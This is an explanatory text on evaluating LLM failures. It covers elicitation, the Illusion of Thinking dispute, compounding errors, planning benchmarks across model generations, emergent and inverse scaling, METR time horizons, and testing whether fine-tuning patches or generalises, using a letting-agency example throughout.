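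Kelly and colleagues found that extra reasoning helped far less with visual perception than with text and symbols, plausibly because written reasoning builds on the model's first reading of the image and more steps do not correct a misreading. Tools for re-examining the image don't reliably fix this either. In Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026), a test on scientific images, models could run code and inspect the images without limit. Claude Sonnet 5.5 made 3.6 times as many tool calls per task as GPT-6.1 Sol but scored about the same, 60% against 59%.

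These scores don't measure how often models fail everyday questions in general. Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models from earlier in 2026 had got it wrong in four tries, so the exam favours questions that models get wrong. Passing a family is also hard. The human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, and someone with that accuracy whose slips were random would get 16 answers in a row right only 21% of the time. The exam is most useful for showing where errors cluster, which for current models is mostly in questions with pictures.

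### Trying to elicit the ability

A failure that persists after repetition and rewording may still come from how the builder asked. Elicitation means trying to get a model to show an ability it already has. Builders usually try the methods that take the fewest resources first, starting with a clearer prompt, then more inference compute, then tools or a better scaffold, and finally some light training.

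*Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs* (Kaj Sotala, 2025) describes a good example. The puzzle was a three-by-three grid with six named pieces and three empty squares, and the models had to find the fewest moves that would turn one arrangement into another. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned at length, apparently double-checked its solution several times, and then described moves in which pieces vanished and reappeared. DeepSeek R1, o3-mini, Grok 3 and GPT-4.5 all moved a piece diagonally at some point, which the rules forbid. GPT-4.5 presented a 30-move answer as "carefully reasoned and optimized".

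The right answer is 15, which a person can confirm without a computer. The six pieces must travel 2, 3, 3, 2, 2 and 3 squares, so no solution can take fewer than 15 moves, and a solver found one that takes 15.

Sotala then opened instead by describing the type of puzzle in general terms and asking Claude how it would find the shortest solution. Claude named a suitable algorithm. When he gave it the same two arrangements in his next message, it wrote and ran a program that found the 15-move solution. Readers who tried other OpenAI models reported that o1 and o3 solved the puzzle without this help by writing a breadth-first search, which examines every position reachable in one move, then in two, and so on. o4-mini-high also gave a valid 15-move answer.

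Claude evidently knew a method but did not use it until Sotala asked about methods. The test does not establish that Claude could track the pieces itself, because the program did that. The failure was therefore one of elicitation for someone who only needs the puzzle solved, but it remained for someone studying whether models can track objects through a series of moves. Sotala tried each model only a few times, so the example gives no failure rates. He took it mainly as evidence about how well models generalise. He first put the probability that reasoning models don't change the overall picture at 70%, then lowered it to at most 30% after discussing it with his readers.

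Builders can easily mistake luck for successful elicitation, because they tend to try a new prompt on the cases that have just failed. If the letting agency's 13 failures were all bad luck, with a 10% risk of failure per message, about 12 of them would come out right on the next try even if the new prompt were no better. The employee should therefore rerun the old prompt on the same cases alongside the new one.

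Suppose she sends each of the 13 messages ten times with the old prompt, and the assistant guesses in 117 of the 130 runs, which rules out bad luck. She then adds an instruction to ask whenever a message could mean two things, and the guesses fall to 26 in 130. Before she credits the new prompt, she should try it on unclear messages she wasn't looking at when she wrote it. She should also try it on clear messages, because an assistant that asks about everything would pass a test with only unclear ones but annoy tenants.

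More inference compute is easy to try, and if it doesn't help, the failure is harder to blame on elicitation. For example, reasoning gave a median gain of zero when models counted identical items. Light training is harder to interpret, because it may teach a new ability instead of revealing an old one. The less training a model needs, and the further the improvement spreads beyond the practised examples, the more likely it is that the ability was already there. Training GPT-4o on the letter r gave mixed evidence, since the gain carried over to m but hardly at all to a.

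If one way of eliciting an ability works reliably on fresh examples, without hinting at the answer, the model has that ability under those conditions. Failed attempts are weaker evidence that the model lacks the ability, because a different attempt might work, but they become more convincing as they become more varied and skilled.

### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

In June 2025, researchers and commentators argued publicly about what caused one set of failures. Shojaee and colleagues, most of them at Apple, tested how reasoning models perform as problems grow. They used four puzzles whose rules stay the same at every size. They avoided mathematics exams because of contamination and because an exam's difficulty can't be adjusted precisely.

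In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2^n − 1 moves. In Checker Jumping, n red and n blue checkers swap places along a line, which takes at least (n + 1)² − 1 moves. In River Crossing, n actors and their n agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is also there. In Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks.

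Shojaee and colleagues mainly compared models with and without written reasoning, using two versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and DeepSeek's R1 and V3. Each model had up to 64,000 tokens for an answer and 25 tries at each puzzle size, and a simulator checked the moves. On small puzzles, the versions without reasoning did as well or better and used fewer tokens. On medium ones, the reasoning versions did better. Past a certain size, which depended on the puzzle, the accuracy of both dropped to zero. Shortly before that point, the reasoning models began to write less, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them an explicit algorithm did not help. The researchers concluded that these models "fail to develop generalizable problem-solving capabilities for planning tasks".

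The best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), came within days. Lawsen, who wrote it largely with Claude Opus, blamed the design of the experiment. His strongest point was that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds three, the size Shojaee and colleagues used, so they had scored models as failing at impossible puzzles. He also noticed that the Blocks World prompt asked for the shortest solution, which can be very hard to find, while the scoring accepted any valid one, so a model that followed the instructions was attempting a harder task than the one it was scored on.

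Lawsen's argument about output length is weaker. At about ten tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for 12 disks, whose 4,095 moves take about 41,000 tokens, but not for 13. Results for 13 or more disks are therefore not evidence about reasoning. But most models had collapsed before nine disks, and eight disks need only 255 moves. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who had welcomed the Apple paper, made this point in answer to its critics. An earlier version of Lawsen's comment put the limit at six or seven disks because it assumed that models rewrite the whole move list at every step. He withdrew that assumption after readers pointed out that it was wrong.

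The remaining suggestion was that models stop early by habit. One transcript says, "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". This habit would explain why token use drops near the collapse. Researchers can test this claim about elicitation by asking for the solution in another way. Lawsen asked four models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. He reports very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, but he ran too few trials to give a reliable rate. The Tower of Hanoi is also a standard programming exercise, so the models may have recalled a correct program from training. Even if they did not, writing a procedure is a different skill from carrying it out for 32,767 moves without error.

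Neither side gave enough weight to how quickly small errors compound. Suppose a model has a 99% chance of making each move correctly, whatever the size of the puzzle, and never corrects a mistake. Its chance of solving a puzzle of k moves perfectly is then 0.99^k.

| Disks | Moves | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% |
| 9 | 511 | 0.6% |

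Plotted against the number of disks, this looks like a sudden collapse, although nothing about the model changes between five disks and nine. Lawsen objects to such arguments because models can notice and repair their errors, and the real error rate need not be constant. Even so, the shape of the curve alone cannot show that reasoning breaks down at a threshold.

Later retests separated the issues better. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (July 2025), Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked for the Tower of Hanoi solution a few moves at a time, which removes the problem of length. The models still had trouble at around eight disks. On solvable River Crossing puzzles, they succeeded with more than 100 pairs. Puzzles that large have a simple solution, because they are solvable only if the boat holds at least four people, and two pairs can then cross and one pair return, repeatedly, until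 everyone is over. The result shows that the impossible puzzles had distorted the original scores, but it doesn't show that the models could solve the small, tightly constrained ones. Shojaee and colleagues had reported that Claude failed with only three pairs, a puzzle that takes 11 moves.

One retest changed the scaffold. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (November 2025), Meyerson and colleagues used a small, cheap model to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. Each call received the current position and the strategy and produced only one move, and the scaffold chose each move by a vote among repeated calls. Voting removes only sporadic errors, so the result is good evidence that the errors on single moves were mostly sporadic. The scaffold supplied the strategy and kept track of the long solution, so the model did not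 have to do either.

The original failure was therefore partly real. Models of that period could not reliably carry out a long procedure on their own in one answer, even within the token limit. That is useful for builders to know, but it is much narrower than the claim that the models cannot reason in a general way.

### Test, scaffold, elicitation or model

With commercial products, it is also hard to say what "the model" is. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) points out that a chat product may combine a model with hidden instructions, filters, web search and other components. The provider can change any of these without notice, so a failure seen in the chat window can be attributed only to the whole product as it was that day. Calling the model directly, with a named version and one's own instructions, removes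 some of this uncertainty. Running an open model, whose parameters anyone can download, removes more, because the version stays fixed and the user controls everything around it.

Michaelov and colleagues give an example from 2023, when accuracy at recognising prime numbers changed by as much as 60% between the March and June releases of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Some people took this as proof that GPT-4 was getting worse. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor then noticed that every number in the test was prime, so GPT-4's score fell when it went from nearly always answering "prime" to nearly always answering "not prime". Neither version was much good at telling primes from other numbers, so the lower score didn't show that GPT-4 had lost an ability.

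The checks below start with the explanations that are easiest to rule out. A failure can have more than one cause, so a builder who finds a fault should fix it and continue with the remaining checks.

| Possible source | What to check | Result that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| Test | Work out the answer independently. Confirm that a solution exists and fits within the output limit. Include cases with different correct answers. | The "wrong" answer is right, or no model could have passed |
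| Scaffold | Read the exact text the model received. Replay it with a fixed model version, then correct the tool replies or missing information by hand. | The model succeeds once its input is correct |
| Elicitation | Compare the old set-up with a clearer prompt, more inference compute, tools and light training, using the same number of runs for each. | Success rises on cases that played no part in designing the change |
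| Model | Repeat the surviving failure on new cases, with rewordings and an unchanged baseline. | The failure recurs with a describable trigger, whatever the help |

The search for the cause of a failure can end early, as it does with the letting agency's six misread calendar replies. The employee replays each reply ten times, and in 52 of the 60 runs the model takes "03/04" to mean 4 March, although in the calendar it stands for 3 April. She changes the calendar tool so that it writes out the month, and the next 60 runs contain no mistakes. The true error rate could still be as high as 5%, and she has tried only six dates. But the fault was in the scaffold, so these failures give her no reason to conclude that the model cannot read a calendar.

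## Measuring whether newer models are removing a failure

Suppose the letting agency's assistant, with its improved prompt, still responds to about 20% of new unclear messages by guessing. Before the employee builds anything to prevent this, she wants to know whether the next model will do it too. She can run a longitudinal comparison, giving the same messages to older and newer models to see how the failure rate has changed.

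### One test, several models

The items, prompts, tools, scoring and number of tries have to be the same for every model. Published scores for older models rarely meet this condition, so it is better to rerun those models before their providers withdraw them, and to save the outputs.

Successive models from one company usually differ in size, training data, post-training and reasoning all at once, so it is hard to tell which change lowered the failure rate. Comparing several sizes from one generation comes close to isolating the effect of pretraining scale. Running one model with reasoning on and then off isolates the effect of inference compute. Isolating the effect of post-training requires an open model whose developer has also released the version from before post-training. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) isolates the effect of the scaffold by giving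 each planning task to a model such as GPT-5.4 both inside a planning system and alone.

The agency's decision should depend on whether model size, reasoning or the scaffold reduces the guessing. If larger models in every generation guess less often, the agency can reasonably wait for a larger one. If the improvement comes from reasoning, the agency can get it today by paying for more tokens. If only the scaffold helps, a new model may make no difference.

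### Why a floor is hard to see early

A failure rate can fall for several generations and then stop falling. In an invented example, the rate is 40% for the first generation and 24% for the second. One explanation is that 8% of the items defeat every model of this kind, and each generation halves the failures above that floor. Another is that there is no floor, and each generation keeps 60% of the failures of the one before. With k counting the generations after the first, the predicted failure rates in percent are:

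floor: 8 + 32 × (1/2)^k

no floor: 40 × 0.6^k

The last column of the table gives the chance that someone who looks only at that generation's result, and picks the curve that fits it better, will pick the right one. It assumes a test of 200 items.

| Generation | With floor | Without floor | Chance of picking the right curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% | 50% |
| 2 | 24% | 24% | 50% |
| 3 | 16% | 14.4% | 62% |
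| 4 | 12% | 8.6% | 78% |
| 5 | 10% | 5.2% | 90% |

At the third generation, the two curves predict 32 and about 29 failures out of 200 items, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If 32 items fail, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 22%. By the fifth generation, the curves predict 20 and about 10 failures. A result of 20 puts the true rate between roughly 6% and 15%, which excludes the lower curve's prediction of 5.2%. The builder would need about 3,300 items at the third generation to be as sure as with 200 at the fifth.

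Real cases are harder than choosing between two exact curves, because the builder has to estimate the starting rate and the rate of decline, and some generations improve more than others. Three falling points, like a small third improvement, are therefore only weak evidence about whether a failure will disappear.

The builder can get an answer sooner by reading the remaining failures. If half of the third generation's errors involve messages that mention two addresses, the builder can write 50 new messages of that kind and test the next model on them. It will fail on nearly all of them if they are the floor, and should get about 40% right if there is no floor. Fifty messages are enough to distinguish these results. The builder should also check the answer key, because if 8% of the official answers are wrong, a model that answers every item correctly will still be marked wrong on 8% of them.

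### How planning went from near-total failure to rivalling specialised software

In automated planning, a program is given a starting situation, a goal and a list of permitted actions, and must find a sequence of those actions that reaches the goal. In the Blocksworld domain, for example, it restacks blocks one at a time. Planning is well suited to comparing models over time because software can check any plan and researchers can generate new tasks of any size.

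In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), Valmeekam, Kambhampati and colleagues reported that GPT-4, their best model, succeeded about 12% of the time on average. When they replaced meaningful names in the tasks with unrelated ones, the models failed almost every time, although this change makes no difference to a classical planner, which is a conventional search program. Kambhampati argued that LLMs cannot plan by themselves, and proposed LLM-Modulo, a set-up in which separate programs check a model's suggested plans.

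OpenAI's reasoning model o1 weakened this case in 2024. *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, by the same group, reported that o1's preview version solved 97.8% of their Blocksworld tasks and 52.8% of the obfuscated ones, but only 23.6% of larger problems that needed 20 to 40 steps. In *A Systematic Evaluation of the Planning and Scheduling Abilities of the Reasoning Model o1*, Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2025) accepted that the improvement was significant but considered accuracy alone misleading, because o1 was slow and its cost was high and unpredictable. In a case study, other ways of using inference compute did just as well at the same price.

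Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) made the fullest comparison across generations in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, and have since extended it to models from 2026. They generated 360 new tasks, 45 in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. Blocksworld tasks had up to 477 blocks, compared with at most five in PlanBench, which earlier studies commonly used. Each model had one attempt per task and no tools. A validator checked every plan, and any valid plan counted, however long. Three classical planners had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory for each task. The table includes the best one, Scorpion Maidu.

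| Model or planner | Solved, meaningful names | Solved, obfuscated | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | 40.8% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | 25.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | 11.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | 12.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | 5.7% |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 | 0% |

The near-total failure at planning was therefore temporary. All of these models are older than GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, so today's best models may well do better still.

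Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 11 more tasks than the planner Scorpion Maidu, a lead too small to establish which is better in general, and their results differ greatly between domains. In Spanner, where an agent collects tools to tighten nuts, Gemini solved all 45 tasks and the planner solved 30. In Rovers, which involves coordinating several planetary vehicles, Gemini solved 16 and the planner solved 31. The three Gemini generations solved 6, 11 and 16 Rovers tasks, so this weakness is shrinking, but the total would badly mislead someone who needs plans of that type.

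The loss from obfuscation fell from 100% for GPT-4.1 to 5.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, a change much too large to be luck. Differences between neighbouring models are less certain, because results from one attempt per task are noisy. Within the Gemini family, the loss rose from 11.8% to 12.9% before it fell, and Gemini 3 Pro solved more Blocksworld tasks with random names (39) than with meaningful ones (35).

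Corrêa and colleagues also looked for signs that the models were remembering the domains. Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning showed that it consistently recognised four of the eight from their structure when every name was random, and never recognised the other four. It lost seven tasks overall in each group, out of 104 in the domains it recognised and 141 in those it did not. If recognition explained its success, it should have lost far more in the second group. Recognising the domain therefore does not seem to have been decisive, though exposure during training may still have helped in both groups, since all eight domains were public.

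It is less clear what removed the failure. Corrêa and colleagues plausibly attribute the improvement from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 to training for problems that require reasoning, but the two models also differ in other ways. Gemini 2.5 Pro already reasoned before answering, and its successor solved 72 more tasks, so the introduction of reasoning cannot explain all of the gains. A cleaner test would run each model at several reasoning budgets.

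LLMs still have disadvantages as planners. Classical planners typically solve these tasks within seconds on one processor core, whereas DeepSeek-R1 needs over 1,000 GiB of graphics-card memory just to run. An LLM also comes with no guarantee that its plan is valid, or that it will find a plan if one exists. A validator can reject invalid plans, but it cannot ensure that the LLM finds a valid one. Classical planners also still have a decisive advantage in optimal planning, where the task is to find a shortest plan. The 360 tasks did not measure that ability, so the rise from 0 to 245 is no evidence of how quickly models are improving at it.

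### Sudden jumps and reversals

All-or-nothing scoring can make steady improvement look abrupt. GPT-4.1 solved 20 planning tasks and GPT-5 solved 205, but a plan with one illegal move in 200 counts as a failure, just like a plan that is nonsense from the start.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo made this argument about LLMs in general in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). Other researchers had described "emergent" abilities that were absent in small models and appeared suddenly in large ones. The paper's explanation relies on errors compounding, as in the Tower of Hanoi.

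If five successive models get each token of a ten-token answer right 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of the time, their chances of getting the whole answer right are about 0.1%, 0.6%, 3%, 11% and 35%. A test that counts only perfect answers would show almost no improvement across the first three models.

Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on arithmetic with the GPT-3 family. Accuracy seemed to jump at the largest sizes, but when they counted how many tokens of each answer were wrong, the same outputs improved smoothly with size. A larger set of test questions also showed that the smaller models already did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks for LLMs, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, one requiring an exact match and the other requiring the model's top choice among several options to be correct. The researchers also produced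 apparent emergence in image networks, where nobody had reported any, by choosing a suitable score.

This does not explain every jump. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues found tasks on which models stayed at chance until their pretraining error fell below a threshold, even with a continuous score. Users also often need the whole answer to be right. A plan with 95% of its moves right is no use to someone who has to carry it out. It makes sense to keep the strict score for deciding whether to deploy a model, and to track a partial score, such as the number of legal moves before the first illegal one, to see whether models that still score zero on the strict measure are improving.

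A trend can also reverse. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie et al., 2023) describes 11 tasks on which larger models do worse, found through a public contest called the Inverse Scaling Prize. In one, a model had to judge whether a bet was worth taking. In the worked examples, every good bet won and every bad bet lost. The final question broke this pattern, for instance with a good bet that lost, and larger models were more likely to judge the bet by its outcome.

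Extending those curves to larger models would have given the wrong prediction for most of the tasks. In *Inverse Scaling Can Become U-Shaped* (2022), Wei, Kim and colleagues tried the tasks on larger models, including one with 540 billion parameters and five times the training compute of any in the contest. Performance still fell with size on four tasks, but it fell and then rose again on six, and rose throughout on one. GPT-4 later reversed the decline on the betting task as well. A likely explanation is that each task contains an easy wrong rule and a harder right one, and that medium-sized models pick up the wrong rule while only the largest pick up the right one.

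So a failure that grows with scale may not persist. The four tasks on which performance kept falling as models grew are better candidates for lasting failures, though only within the range of sizes that Wei and colleagues tried.

### Tests that stop being informative

A test is saturated when the best models get nearly everything right. On Blocksworld, o1-preview solved 97.8% of 600 tasks and failed only about 13, so a much better model could hardly have scored higher. A test can also be too hard to show progress. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.1 both solved none of the 360 obfuscated tasks, so easier items were needed to detect any progress between them. A test with adjustable difficulty, such as one that varies the number of blocks, stays useful longer than a fixed list of questions, provided that every model gets the same range of sizes.

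Contamination is especially harmful when comparing older and newer models, because newer models have had more opportunity to see the questions, and the resulting gain looks like progress. The test's builder can keep part of the test private and write fresh items by the same method for each new generation of models. Old and new models then answer both the original and the fresh items. If the new model beats the old one by 20 points on the original items but by only 5 on the fresh ones, most of the apparent progress was probably due to contamination.

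### When more reasoning makes results worse

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks on which accuracy falls as a model reasons for longer. In the simplest tasks, they tell the model that it has, say, an apple and an orange, insert up to five irrelevant remarks about probabilities, or snippets of Python code, and then ask how many fruits it has (always two).

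With little or no reasoning, Claude Opus 4 was almost always right. As it reasoned for longer, its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% with the probability remarks and to about 80% with the code. Its written reasoning mentions the simple answer and then returns to the distractions. OpenAI's o3 stayed fairly stable with the probability remarks and improved with longer reasoning on the code. Because models from the same period behaved so differently, long reasoning by itself is very unlikely to cause the failure.

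Gema and colleagues tested the effect of reasoning length in two ways. In one set-up they told the model how much to reason. In the other they let it decide, collected five answers to each question, and compared the shorter ones with the longer ones. With five distractors, DeepSeek R1's accuracy dropped from 70% to 30% in the second set-up, but not in the first. A confused model may write more because it is confused, so a long answer can be a symptom of the error rather than its cause. The results from the first set-up are therefore better evidence that additional reasoning does harm. On logic puzzles, Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini did better when told to reason for longer, but when they chose the length themselves, their longer answers were less accurate.

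Some failures were easy to fix. When models had to predict students' grades, longer reasoning made them rely less on sensible assumptions and more on plausible but irrelevant features. Adding a few worked examples to the prompt largely corrected this.

Training can help too. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) describes models that answer questions about sound. Without reasoning training, performance collapsed as the reasoning got longer. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it fluctuated without clear benefit. After training that rewarded the quality of the reasoning process and penalised overthinking, accuracy rose to a peak of 77.1% at only 35 to 40 tokens of reasoning, so the result does not show that long reasoning had become useful.

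The evidence from 2026 is more mixed. Hägele and colleagues found that the share of error that is random grows as models reason longer, though total error may still fall. In Dai and Fan's counting task, reasoning typically neither helped nor hurt.

Larger models had done worse on the tasks from the Inverse Scaling Prize, but accuracy on those tasks fell little when Gema and colleagues let reasoning models think for longer. A failure that gets worse as one factor increases may not change with another, so a builder who sees accuracy fall with longer reasoning should try shorter reasoning before concluding anything about the next model.

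### What METR's time horizons leave out

The most widely cited trend in AI progress comes from METR, which measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. For METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, people with experience in software, machine learning or cybersecurity attempted most of the tasks, and METR averaged the times of those who succeeded. Each model then attempts every task six times. METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time t, which can be written as

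P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the 50% time horizon, because the chance of success is one half when t = h, and β determines how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. A horizon of two hours means that the model would succeed about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours, not that it can work alone for two hours.

On METR's original plot, time horizons doubled about every four months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the plot in November with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty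 in how long the tasks take humans, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The trend is strong evidence that progress on software tasks with checkable answers has not stalled.

It is much weaker evidence about any one failure. Suppose some failure makes a model get 5% of tasks wrong whatever their length, and no new model ever fixes it. The chance of success becomes

P(success) = 0.95 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

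This equals one half when (t/h)^β is 0.9. With β = 1, the failure makes the measured horizon 10% shorter in every generation, so the horizon still doubles just as fast. The 80% horizon is 25% shorter and also doubles just as fast. But the model can't reach 96% reliability on any task, however short. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, because measuring it would take many more very short tasks, but expects it to follow a similar trend to the others. That expectation would be wrong if even one persistent failure affected more than 1% of tasks.

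Some failures in METR's results look systematic. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, near GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its 50% success rate therefore partly reflects tasks it could not do under those conditions. The horizon doesn't show what those tasks had in common, which a builder would want to know.

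Individual horizons are also imprecise. ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error in the human times, as large as the normal variation between people, would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Multiplying a horizon by the same factor also doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

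Saturation has affected this measure too. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, writes that Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon was estimated at about 12 hours, but the 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because the suite contained so few long tasks. *How to game the METR plot* criticises an earlier stage, when only 14 tasks fell in the range that mattered most. Solving one or two more of them would have raised a model's horizon considerably, and most were the kind of cybersecurity and machine-learning tasks that AI companies deliberately train for.

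When METR replaced its set of tasks in January 2026, its estimates for the same models changed. METR (2026) reported that the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. The estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. The general trend remained similar, but anyone who combined older models' scores on the old tasks with newer models' scores on the new tasks would have mixed the effect of changing the test with the change in the models.

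The largest disagreement is about how far the trend applies outside METR's tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares 80% horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with figures from inside AI companies, and calculates that the extrapolations are 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times for Google. The gap is probably real, but ratios at 80% success exaggerate it if some tasks are impossible for reasons unrelated to their length. If a fifth of the tasks staff assign fail because the agent lacks access to a system, success never exceeds 80%, and the 80% horizon is zero even for a model that completes every other task. Naam discusses impossible tasks as an objection to his argument.

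OpenAI has itself reported a gap of this kind. Newsroom America notes that the company's models do worse on real tasks assigned by its employees than on the easier, more checkable tasks in METR's original suite, although people disagree about what the difference means.

Tasks that call for judgement are further behind, according to the same summary. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR now rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* warns that the acceleration it measured, mostly in programming and mathematics, may not extend to work that is harder to check.

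The letting agency's problem is further still from what METR measures. METR designs its tasks to be self-contained and well specified, so a model can do them all without noticing that a message has two meanings. The employee can therefore learn almost nothing from even a very long horizon about whether the next model will ask a tenant which building they meant. She would learn more by running her own unclear messages on three or four generations of models.

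## Testing whether training removes a failure or only patches it

Instead of waiting for a new model, the letting agency could fine-tune its current one on a few hundred unclear messages, each paired with a good reply. The model would very probably stop guessing at those messages, but it might still guess at others. A patch is a fix that removes the failure on the tested examples but leaves closely related failures in place. Results on the tested examples alone can't distinguish a patch from a general fix.

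### Sotala's argument

Kaj Sotala built a case against LLMs on this problem in his 2025 essay with the sliding puzzle, *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs*. His other examples are just as simple. He told Claude to coach a user by asking exactly one question at a time, but it kept asking several. In a story, a character left her jacket in a closet with an object in its pocket, but later in the scene Claude had her touch the object as if she were still wearing the jacket. Claude also suggested that federal agents investigating a haunted hospital pose as health inspectors, even though they had the legal authority to walk in.

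Sotala is certain that LLMs could do these tasks after a little training on them. He worries because the models had already trained on plenty of similar material, yet failed to apply it to tasks that a schoolchild could often do. He doubts that such a system could cope with real novelty, as artificial general intelligence (AGI) by definition must. Training on the failed tasks would not remove that doubt, so he writes that a later model solving everything in the essay "will not update my position at all".

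Sotala is right that success on a published task may only mean that someone trained on it. Success on his own examples therefore wouldn't be enough to prove him wrong, so a test of his view needs other evidence. He was writing just after GPT-4.5 had disappointed many people, and he says he would take the idea that scaling could lead to AGI more seriously if larger models again brought better generalisation at the old rate. In the comments he also predicts that models trained on his examples will still show "puzzling deficiencies" in important tasks nobody has trained them for.

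As it stands, the prediction is too easy to satisfy, because with so many people using LLMs, somebody will always find a puzzling deficiency. The prediction becomes testable if the tasks come from a fixed procedure. Each year, people who have not seen the newest model could write 100 simple tasks following the same instructions, then count how many the model fails on the first attempt. If the count fell from 30 to 15 to 4, that would be strong evidence against Sotala. If it stayed near 30 while benchmark scores rose, he would look right.

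Several replies question whether the failures are special to LLMs. One commenter points out that people also transfer knowledge badly, and often fail to recognise a familiar puzzle when its names and appearance change. People then remember the correction, so on this view LLMs lack memory, which developers can add. Another commenter notes that many predictions about LLMs' limits have failed within months. Sotala answers that the opposite prediction has a poor record too, since people keep announcing that the newest model really reasons and then finding the same kinds of mistake.

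He came to think that reasoning would probably help after thinking through how it might. A model could learn to check each instruction in turn, or to check what it has written for contradictions. These habits would catch most of his examples and many others. Later reports in the comments are mixed. GPT-5 blocked a noughts and crosses trap that had beaten earlier models, but only when it used reasoning. Claude Opus 4, checking whether a coach's messages kept to a maximum of ten sentences, repeatedly marked messages as violations because they were shorter than that.

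### The held-out-family test

Sotala's distinction between learning a task and learning something more general can be turned into a procedure. Before any training, the employee writes down a definition of the family of tasks. For the letting agency, this might be "messages with two reasonable readings, where a careful agent would ask which one is meant". The employee then divides the family by kind of ambiguity and trains the model on only one kind. A random split would be a weaker test, because near copies of the same message would end up in both the training and test sets.

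She tests the trained model on the messages it practised, new messages of the same kind, other members of the family, and more distant relatives from another business. She also checks whether training has made the model worse at handling clear messages or at an unrelated skill. Ranking the tests by distance takes judgement, so she should write down the order in advance, or she may be tempted to classify whatever improved as a distant relative.

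In an invented example, she fine-tunes two models on the same 400 messages, which don't make clear which building the tenant means. Model A's examples contain only the message and the right reply, while Model B's also spell out the two readings before the reply. Each figure is a failure rate on 200 items.

| Test set | Before | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practised messages, unclear building | 20% | 0% | 2% |
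| New messages, unclear building | 20% | 4% | 3% |
| Unclear dates | 22% | 21% | 6% |
| Unclear requests to a garage | 25% | 26% | 10% |
| Clear messages (asks needlessly) | 2% | 13% | 3% |
| Questions about written policies | 5% | 6% | 5% |

The share of failures that training removed is

R = 1 − (failure rate after) / (failure rate before)

The two models have similar R on new messages about buildings, 80% for model A and 85% for model B. On unclear dates, R is 5% for A and 73% for B. Model A's improvement there is one point, or two messages out of 200, which is well within chance, while B's is 32 messages. Model A seems to have learned to ask whenever a tenant mentions a building, which would also explain its needless questions.

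A patch can still be worth having. Suppose the agency receives 1,000 clear messages a month and 100 unclear ones, and that 70 of the unclear ones are about buildings and 30 about dates. Model A would prevent about 12 of the 21 wrong guesses but ask 110 more needless questions. Model B would prevent about 17 and ask ten more needless questions. If Model A's extra questions could be eliminated, an agency whose unclear messages are mostly about buildings might reasonably be content with it.

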